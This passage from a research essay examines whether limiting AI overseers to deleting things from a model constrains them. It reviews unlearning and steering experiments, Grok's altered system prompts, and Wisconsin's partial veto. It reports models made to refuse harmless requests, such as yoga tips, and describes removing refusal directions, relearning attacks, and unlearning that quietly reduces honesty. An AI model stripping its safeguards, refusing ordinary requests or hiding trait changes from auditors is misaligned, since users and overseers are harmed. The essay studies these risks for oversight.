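The double bars stand for the length of a vector, c sets the strength of the change, and λ is again the weight on preservation. The first term moves the activations on the forget set, by c units along v in the first formula and by c times the amount of v they already contain in the second. With c = 1, the target in the second formula is ordinary ablation. In both formulas, the second term penalises any change on the retain set, which was ordinary Wikipedia text.

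The forget set was the hazardous biology and cybersecurity text that comes with WMDP. These are the results for Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, in percent. The last column is a score on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test built around common misconceptions.

| Version | WMDP | MMLU | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.4 | 58.4 | 55.0 |
| Truthfulness added | 28.2 | 54.9 | 62.3 |
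| Random direction added | 25.6 | 55.9 | 55.9 |
| Truthfulness ablated | 32.9 | 52.0 | 40.0 |
| Random direction ablated | 50.2 | 57.7 | 55.6 |

Adding the truthfulness direction and ablating it both made the model forget most of the hazardous material. Addition also made the model more truthful and ablation made it much less truthful, although neither the forget set nor the retain set was about truthfulness. Random directions barely changed the truthfulness score, so the effect comes from the truthfulness direction and not from unlearning in general. Mistral-7B showed the same pattern, with its truthfulness score rising from 42.6 to 49.9 after addition and falling to 37.4 after ablation.

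Unlearning can therefore install a trait. An overseer with permission to delete knowledge of biological weapons could pick a target that also makes the model less honest. An auditor who checked only WMDP and MMLU would see a successful deletion and a moderate drop in MMLU score.

### Other traits that came with the deletion

Dang and colleagues changed several traits this way, including truthfulness and refusal. On Llama 3 8B, adding a refusal direction while unlearning raised refusals of harmless requests from 3.8% to 100%. Ablating the direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 98.1% to 1.9%. Random directions changed these figures by at most one percentage point. The effects on Zephyr were weaker. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 8.6% to 37.5%, and refusals of harmful ones fell from 90.3% to 49.0%. The test counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm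 sorry", so it can't distinguish a useful answer from nonsense.

Some of the other traits had even less to do with the forget set. After unlearning with a direction for Japanese, Zephyr used Japanese in half of its continuations of English sentences, up from none. With a direction for naming capitals, it gave the right capital 69.0% of the time when shown only a country's name, up from 24.6%. The original model got 91.5% right when the prompt asked for the capital, so the unlearning changed how the model responded to a bare country name rather than adding knowledge of the capitals.

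The change in truthfulness seems to come from the direction, and the forgetting from the training. When Dang and colleagues added or ablated the truthfulness direction at run time, without training, truthfulness changed in the same way as it had with training. But the models didn't selectively lose the hazardous knowledge. Their WMDP and MMLU scores either both stayed the same or both fell.

### Ablations that went far past zero

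Dang and colleagues' ablations were much stronger than deletion. They used a coefficient c of 50 for truthfulness on Zephyr, and mostly between 40 and 120 for other traits. If a text's activations contain 0.2 units of truthfulness, ordinary ablation reduces this to 0. With c = 50, the target is 0.2 − 50 × 0.2 = −9.8, which is nearly fifty times the original amount with the opposite sign. The additive version on the same model used c = 14, so its target would be 0.2 + 14 = 14.2. The two versions are therefore more like pushes in opposite directions than an addition and a deletion.

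The drop in truthfulness is therefore evidence about reversing a trait, and deleting the trait might have reduced truthfulness less. The refusal result doesn't depend on reversal, because ordinary ablation was enough in Arditi and colleagues' experiments. A rule that permits ablation should still cap c at 1, since a larger value lets an overseer reverse a trait while calling the change a removal.

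The sentiment results show another difference between the two versions. Dang and colleagues ablated a direction running from positive to negative sentiment and had Zephyr classify sentences from film reviews. The share of negative reviews it called positive rose from 13.3% to 53.2%. They present this as a shift toward positive sentiment, and report that ablating the opposite direction, from negative to positive, has the opposite effect. But the ablation formula contains v twice, so reversing v changes nothing:

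(h·(−v))(−v) = (h·v)v

The two supposedly different ablations are the same operation. They produce identical WMDP and MMLU scores on Zephyr, and scores within 0.2 points of each other on Mistral.

If each pair is really one model, the ablation mainly made the model worse at telling positive reviews from negative ones. Zephyr also called 28.2% of positive reviews negative, up from 4.3%. With equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, the share it called positive would have risen only from 52% to 60%. On Mistral, the same calculation gives a fall from 47% to 33%, so the ablation shifted that share in opposite directions on the two models.

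Adding a direction gave more control than ablating it, because the overseer can choose the sign of the push. Adding the negative-to-positive direction raised the share of negative reviews that Zephyr called positive to 44.9%, and adding its opposite raised the share of positive reviews that Zephyr called negative to 26.5%. Ablation doesn't allow that choice directly, though with a large c the forget texts could determine the sign, because the push reverses whatever those texts already contain.

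### Random targets as a safeguard

Adding a random direction made Zephyr forget as well as adding truthfulness did, while ablating a random direction left most of the knowledge in place. Addition moves the activations by c units whatever the direction, which is enough to disrupt them. Ablation moves them only in proportion to what they already contain, and they contain very little of a random direction. Dang and colleagues prove that for a random direction u in a space of d dimensions,

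P(|u·v| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − 2exp(−(d − 1)ε²/2)

With 4,096 dimensions and ε = 0.05, the probability is at least 98.8%, so a random target is very unlikely to resemble any particular concept, such as loyalty to a politician.

This suggests a safeguard for unlearning orders. The overseer could name the material to forget, and a public lottery could draw the target vector. The vector would have to stay fixed during training, because the WMDP score fell only to 53.1% when Dang and colleagues drew a new one at every step. They recommend that developers document the forget set, the retain set and the target concept, and have someone review all three before deployment. A lottery would make the target concept easier to review but would leave the choice of texts open to abuse.

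Intervening on random targets can also damage a model. In one run with a random direction, Mistral answered neither "positive" nor "negative" for 93.2% of positive reviews.

### Costs and relearning

Ablation lowered Zephyr's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 6.4 points, compared with 3.5 for addition, and it removed less of the hazardous knowledge. The gap widened when Dang and colleagues moved the intervention from layer 7 to layer 15, where the MMLU score was 55.6% after adding truthfulness and 40.1% after ablating it. They suggest that concepts become more entangled in deeper layers.

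However, the two versions weighted preservation differently. In the truthfulness experiments, λ was 1,200 for addition and 20 for ablation. Dang and colleagues tuned each version separately, which is reasonable for showing that both work but makes it hard to tell which does less damage. Some of the extra damage from ablation may come from the lower weight or the overshoot.

They also tried to bring the knowledge back. In one attack, they fine-tuned Zephyr on five texts from the biology forget set. In another, they averaged the difference between the unlearned model's activations and the original's, then ablated that direction. The table gives accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, on which the original model scored 63.9%.

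| Version | Before attack | After fine-tuning | After ablating the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness added | 29.7% | 25.3% | 62.8% |
| Refusal added | 26.2% | 44.8% | 62.5% |
| Random direction added | 26.8% | 59.0% | 62.8% |
| Truthfulness ablated | 39.8% | 63.8% | 54.4% |
| Refusal ablated | 48.3% | 61.5% | 60.6% |

The versions that added a concept resisted fine-tuning better, and the one that added truthfulness recovered none of the removed knowledge. But fine-tuning also cut that model's MMLU score from 54.9% to 47.4%, so the knowledge may have failed to return because fine-tuning damaged the model. Fine-tuning on larger sets of forget texts, or on texts about related subjects, restored the knowledge fully.

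The second attack reversed the order. Addition shifts all the forbidden text by about the same vector, which probably makes the shift easy to find and delete. This attack is less of a practical threat because it requires the original model, and anyone with that model already has the knowledge. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that both versions may only mask the knowledge in the model.

The experiments used models with 7 to 8 billion weights and changed only some of them. Both versions change the weights through training, so a strict deletion-only rule would forbid the ablative version too.

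### Refusal in both directions

The best-known experiment of this kind is older and involved no unlearning. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. Ablating a single direction suppressed each model's refusals, and adding the same direction at one layer made the model refuse harmless requests. With the direction added, Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous.

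This is strong evidence that one direction can work both ways, but it doesn't show that most directions do, because the selection process excluded those that worked only one way. For each model, Arditi and colleagues computed many candidate directions and picked the one that best suppressed refusal when ablated and induced it when added, with little other change.

Ablating the refusal direction also left Llama 2 7B able to follow an instruction to refuse. The model's standard system prompt includes an instruction to avoid harmful content. With that prompt, the ablated model produced harmful answers to only 22.6% of test requests, compared with 79.9% without it.

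In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) separately studied refusals that came from safety training and refusals that came from an instruction to decline everything, using Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each kind, they found up to five directions and tested the effect of adding them or ablating all of them at once. A single direction was enough to induce or suppress the safety-trained refusals, and using more made little difference. Even five directions didn't reliably control the refusals that came from the instruction.

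On Qwen, ablating three or more directions began to make the answers incoherent, so an overseer can't simply keep deleting directions until the behaviour is gone. Wang and colleagues tuned the layer and strength for addition but ablated across the middle third of the layers by default, which may have favoured addition.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies distinct directions for eleven kinds of refusal and non-compliance, such as declining unsafe requests and declining incomplete ones. But steering along any of them gave a similar trade-off between refusing too much and too little, and the choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusals. Removing "the" refusal direction may therefore remove one of several directions with nearly the same effect.

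### Ordinary fine-tuning after each kind of edit

Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, tested which kind of edit lasts longer. They wrote a removal and an amplification into the weights of five chat models, using one formula with opposite signs:

W becomes W − a·d(dᵀW) to weaken a behaviour
W becomes W + a·d(dᵀW) to strengthen it

Here d is the behaviour's direction and a is the strength. In the first line, a = 1 means full deletion. The second line multiplies what is already there, so it can't create a behaviour from nothing. Glass and colleagues weakened refusal and strengthened brevity, then fine-tuned the edited models on ordinary data, using either example answers or reinforcement learning.

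| Average over five models | Original | After the edit | After training on examples | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 90% | 6% | 61% | 7% |
| Length of brief answers, in tokens | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 59.4 |

On average, training on examples undid 69% of the removal's effect and 27% of the amplification's. Reinforcement learning undid almost none of either. Results varied widely between models, and in SOLAR 10.7B, training on examples undid both edits entirely.

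Removal looks less durable here, but the training data probably matters more than the kind of edit. About 0.1% of the examples were refusals, which worked directly against the removal, while few examples called for longer answers. Glass and colleagues also warn that the two measures aren't directly comparable, because refusal rates, unlike answer lengths, have a ceiling.

They also found that fine-tuning never reversed more than 0.79% of an edit, even when the behaviour came back, so the models must have come to refuse in another way. This matters more for auditors than their other finding, because an auditor who checked that a deletion was still in the weights could have wrongly concluded that it still worked. Such recovery can also help the public, since ordinary fine-tuning may restore a safeguard that someone deleted.

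### Deleting a concept or swapping it for another

Iterative nullspace projection removes a concept more thoroughly than deleting one direction. A researcher trains a linear classifier to detect the concept in a model's activations, deletes the direction the classifier uses, and trains another classifier on what remains. After several rounds, a new classifier should barely be able to detect the concept. A counterfactual version of the method moves the activations to the other side of each classifier's boundary instead of deleting the direction. In the earlier toy model, where deletion takes (3, 4) to (0, 4), the counterfactual version might give (−3, 4).

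Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026), in *Refusal Beyond a Single Direction*, tested both deletion and swapping on refusal. Deletion left the activations between those for harmful requests and those for harmless ones, while swapping moved them into the opposite group. The researchers suggest that a model represents the absence of a concept differently from its opposite. If so, removal can put the model in a state it rarely or never reaches on real text, where its behaviour may be hard to predict. The comparison is preliminary and covers only refusal.

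In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measured how well deletions and swaps change a target property and leave another alone. They used BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words, on sentences such as "the boy with the keys [blank] the door". The target property was whether the subject, "boy", was singular or plural, and the property to leave alone was whether the other noun, "keys", was singular or plural. After each intervention, they used separate classifiers, called validation probes, to read both properties from the activations.

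Completeness measures how fully the intervention changed the target, and selectivity how little it changed the other property. Both run from 0 to 1. Reliability combines them:

reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

These are the scores in BERT's final layer, with each method at its most reliable setting:

| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
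|---|---|---|---|
| Nullspace projection (deletion) | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE (deletion) | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| Counterfactual version of nullspace projection | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Three nonlinear swaps | 0.73–0.89 | 0.37–0.40 | 0.51–0.55 |

Deletion was more selective but had much less of the intended effect. The first and third rows use the same classifiers, so the difference between them comes from how each method used the directions. Deletion was also the least reliable method in nearly every earlier layer.

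Part of the gap may come from how the test defines success. A deletion is complete when the probe assigns exactly 50% to singular and 50% to plural, while a swap is complete when it assigns 100% to the new value. If the probe assigns 80% to plural after an intervention on a singular subject, the intervention scores 0.8 as a swap but only 0.4 as a deletion, because the two probabilities are still unequal.

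Canby and colleagues argue that the problem lies in deletion itself. Replacing "boy" with "boys" gives a real sentence, but no English sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural, so there is no example of what the activations should look like after a deletion. The probes were not trained on such activations, so their outputs may be a poor guide to what information remains. Traits without a natural neutral state should be the hardest to delete cleanly. Grammatical number is an extreme case, whereas a model could more plausibly lack knowledge of a particular virus.

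### Which kind did better on which measure

| Measure | Better result | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting hazardous knowledge | Addition | The ablations overshot |
| Keeping general knowledge | Addition | It had 60 times the weight on preservation |
| Resisting brief relearning | Addition of a concept | More training restored the knowledge |
| Resisting deletion of the change | Ablation | The attacker needs the original model |
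| Lasting through ordinary fine-tuning | Amplification | The data opposed only the removal |
| Fully changing the target | Swap | The probes never saw a neutral state |
| Leaving another property alone | Deletion | One simple task on an early model |

The first four rows come from Dang and colleagues, the fifth from Glass and colleagues, and the last two from Canby and colleagues. In the last row, deletion beats the best swap by a small margin and the nonlinear swaps by a large one. A fairer test of the first two rows would keep the weight on preservation constant and use c = 1 for ablation, but such a weak push might not make the model forget anything.

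## How the powers to add and delete have been used in practice

Experiments can show what a power to delete or add makes possible, but not how people use it. The public record for AI models is short, consisting mainly of changes to the written instructions of one chatbot, Grok, and a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over terms of use. None of these cases involved an overseer who could only delete. The closest precedent is the power Wisconsin governors have had since 1930 to delete parts of spending bills, which several have used to write new law.

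### Changes to Grok's instructions

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions on his social network, X. In February 2025 an xAI employee added a line to its system prompt telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". According to Fortune (2025), xAI let users read the prompt, and several spotted the line. xAI removed it after users pointed it out. Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, said the employee had not asked anyone for confirmation and, according to The Decoder (2025), called the change "obviously not in line with our values".

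The employee added text to keep criticism of two powerful people out of Grok's answers. A removal-only rule would have forbidden this if it applied to the operation performed, but could have allowed it if it applied to the intent, which was to suppress criticism.

On 14 May 2025, someone altered the prompt of the version of Grok that replies to posts on X, which made it bring up a subject instead of avoiding one. Grok began posting about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said in a statement quoted by IT-Online that the change had directed Grok "to provide a specific response on a political topic". People could notice the change without inspecting the prompt, and Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* called the shift in Grok's opinions "impossible to ignore".

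Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI reversed the change and called it unauthorised. The company already had a review process for prompt changes, but whoever made this one bypassed it. A deletion-only rule would have needed better enforcement than that process had. xAI then began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could review every change. It did not name the person responsible, and for both episodes the main public evidence about who acted is the company's own account.

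The July episode is harder to explain. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the weekend of 4 July, xAI told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Grok then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI instead blamed deprecated instructions that an update late on 7 July had brought back into use. It said the update was live for 16 hours before it disabled the chatbot on X. Willison (2025) reproduces the lines that xAI identified as the cause after "multiple ablations and experiments". One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering.

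These lines were additions that loosened a restraint, and xAI undid them by deletion, removing the old code and publishing the new prompt. A line deleted from a prompt has no effect on new conversations, so this is about as clean as removal gets. But "deprecated" means xAI had already retired these instructions, and they could come back because they were still in the code, much as unlearned knowledge comes back when it is still in the weights. The clean-up was also uneven. The Decoder found that xAI had removed the permission to be politically incorrect from Grok 3's prompt, while Grok 4's prompt still had a version of it for well-supported statements.

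The same article reports that Grok 4 looked up Musk's opinions on contentious questions, although its prompt asked for sources representing all sides. Nobody seems to have written this behavior into the prompt. Willison thought the most likely explanation was that the model had information that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI. If so, the prompt contained no line that could be deleted to stop the behavior. xAI has since said that Grok 4 no longer does this.

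People have deleted the refusal direction from the weights of some open models and published the edited copies. Fafuła's study of share forecasts used Gemma and Qwen models edited in this way.

### Anthropic's limits on military use

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon concerned terms of use, not edits to a model's weights. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use its technology for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted access to the models for all lawful purposes, so the two sides disagreed over whether to lift two restraints. After negotiations failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The designation restricts the use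 of Claude by the military, and by defence contractors in their Pentagon work.

The Pentagon relied on two legal designations, which Anthropic challenged in separate courts. In August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco found one unlawful. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to treat the continued integration of Claude into its systems as a national-security risk. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

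On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued in its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), that the ruling gives the head of the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that the company warned that American firms now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

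A deletion-only rule would not have protected Anthropic's limits, since striking a clause from a contract is a deletion. The case fits the earlier worry that such a rule still allows restraints to be removed, and it suggests that a government may care more about removing restraints than about adding anything to a model. It is weaker evidence of abuse, because the Pentagon asked only for lawful uses and people disagree about whether a supplier should be able to limit those. A contract clause also works differently from a trained refusal. A model may still decline some requests after the clause is removed, or comply with requests that break the contract while the clause is in force.

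### Changes that nobody notices

These episodes became public because users could read Grok's prompt and see its replies, and because Anthropic went to court, so they are weak evidence of how common such changes are. An edit to the weights of a private model inside a ministry might leave no public trace.

The record probably also overstates how common improper additions are relative to improper deletions, because people are more likely to notice a chatbot that keeps raising a strange subject than one that never cites a certain newspaper. In February 2025, users caught the suppression because they could read the instruction. They would have had no instruction to read if the employee had instead deleted the same sources from a search index.

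These cases also can't give us a rate, because nobody has counted all the changes, proper or improper, that developers make to their models. Three of the cases come from one company, xAI, within six months. xAI may have been unusually careless, or its prompts and its chatbot's replies may have been unusually easy for outsiders to see.

### The Wisconsin governor's partial veto

Wisconsin has a much longer record of using a veto that works mainly by deletion. Voters created it in 1930 as a check on the legislature's control of the budget, according to CSG Midwest's *Extent of Wisconsin governors' veto authority again in hands of voters* (2026). The governor may approve a bill that appropriates money "in whole or in part". Wisconsin Law Journal (2025) reports that no other state lets its governor change the meaning of a spending bill by striking words, numbers and punctuation.

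In 2023 Wisconsin's Democratic governor, Tony Evers, asked the Republican legislature to raise the limit on school districts' revenue by $350 per pupil in the first year and $650 in the second, with later increases tied to inflation. The legislature allowed $325 in each of two school years, 2023–24 and 2024–25, with no automatic increases afterwards. Evers obtained the long-running increase it had refused him solely by deleting text from the bill. He struck out words, digits and a hyphen, so that "2024–25" became "2425" and the provision ran until that year. Unless a later law intervenes, the limit will rise by $325 in each of 402 years instead of two, for a total of $130,650 per pupil instead of $650. The state senate voted to override the veto, but the assembly declined to vote on it.

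Courts and voters had already placed several limits on the power:

| Year | Limit | Set by |
|---|---|---|
| 1935 | What remains must be a complete and workable law | State supreme court |
| 1936 | The bill must contain an appropriation | State supreme court |
| 1988 | What remains must be related to the original bill | State supreme court |
| 1990 | No new words made by deleting letters | Voters |
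| 2008 | No new sentences made from parts of two or more | Voters |

Voters set each limit after a governor used a particular trick. In 1987 Governor Tommy Thompson struck out "48 hours" and formed "ten days" by deleting letters and words from another sentence. People called this the "Vanna White" veto, after the television host who reveals letters on a game show. In the 2005 budget, Governor Jim Doyle kept 20 words of a 752-word section to form a new sentence that moved $427 million from the transportation fund to the general fund (Ballotpedia, 2025). By Yudkowsky's measure, picking 20 words out of 752 is about 130 bits of choice, while accepting or rejecting a whole bill is one bit.

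Two taxpayers challenged Evers's veto, but the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld it by four votes to three in *Lemieux v. Evers* (2025). The taxpayers argued that 402 years cannot be "part" of two years. Justice Jill Karofsky replied that the court had required a smaller result only where a governor writes in a new spending figure. Justice Rebecca Dallet reached the same outcome for a different reason. She wrote that, under the court's precedents, a veto approves a bill "in part" if what remains is a complete and workable law. The taxpayers also argued that the 1990 limit should cover digits, but the majority held that it covers only letters, so it protects "ten" but not "10". In dissent, Justice Brian Hagedorn wrote that the court was treating bills as "alphanumeric ingredients from which the governor can cook up whatever he pleases".

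Governors of both parties have stretched the power in this way. For example, Scott Walker, a Republican, turned a one-year moratorium on certain school referendums into a 1,000-year one (Redman, 2026, *Wisconsin voters pass two of three constitutional amendments*).

In November 2026 Wisconsin voted on a further limit, which would stop governors from using the partial veto to create or increase any tax or fee, or to authorise one (Somers, Wisconsin, *Type C Notice of Referendum*, 2026). Redman reports that it passed with 51% of the vote, and Goldstein's *Two Republican constitutional amendments pass, one fails. Here's what that means* (2026) also reports that it passed. WFRV's *2/3 State Referendums fail on the November 3 Wisconsin ballot* (2026) reports that it failed by 50.7% to 49.3%, with 98% of votes counted. The margins are so similar that WFRV probably mistook the votes in favour for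 votes against. Walker's moratorium created no tax or fee, so the new limit would probably still allow it.

### How far the comparison with models goes

In Wisconsin, as in the pruning experiments, a ban on adding did little to constrain someone who could choose freely which of many small pieces to delete. In 2025, some legislators proposed letting governors veto only whole sections or reduce amounts of money. A similar rule for AI models would let overseers delete only large components from a fixed list.

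The courts also looked mainly at whether a veto only deleted text and whether the remaining text could work as law, not at how much the policy had changed. In the 1970s they upheld a veto that made optional referendums on local tax increases compulsory. They upheld another that let taxpayers direct a dollar of state money to a campaign fund, where the original bill had let them give a dollar of their own. Checking only that an overseer set weights to zero would likewise miss equally large changes in a model's behavior.

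Limiting the result of an edit can constrain an overseer more than banning additions does, as the exception for spending figures shows. In 1995 the court let a governor cross out $350,000 and write in $250,000. This addition could only reduce spending, whereas Evers's deletion made a provision last 201 times as long. An equivalent rule for models would require that an edit make the model do less of some listed thing and no more of anything else. Checking this would be much harder than comparing two sums of money.

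In a second case from 2025, the court unanimously threw out a partial veto because the bill appropriated $0 (McCarthy, 2025, *Developments in the Governor's Partial Veto Authority*). The legislature can therefore create a programme in one bill and fund it in another, so that only the funding is subject to partial veto. A developer could likewise keep a safeguard outside the weights that overseers may edit, for instance in a separate program that monitors the model's answers.

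The comparison fails because deletions from a bill are easier to understand than deletions from a model. Evers could tell exactly what his deletions would do before he made them, and anyone who read the new law could see that it ran until 2425. An overseer who zeroes weights would have to find useful deletions by computer search and then test the result. But that search can cover billions of weights, while a governor's staff have only the text of a bill to search.

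Wisconsin's governor also faces an opponent that can respond to deletions, while a ministry that deletes refusals from its own copy of a model does not. The legislature can override a veto with a supermajority or write a new rule into the next budget, and it drafts its bills knowing that a governor from the other party may edit them.
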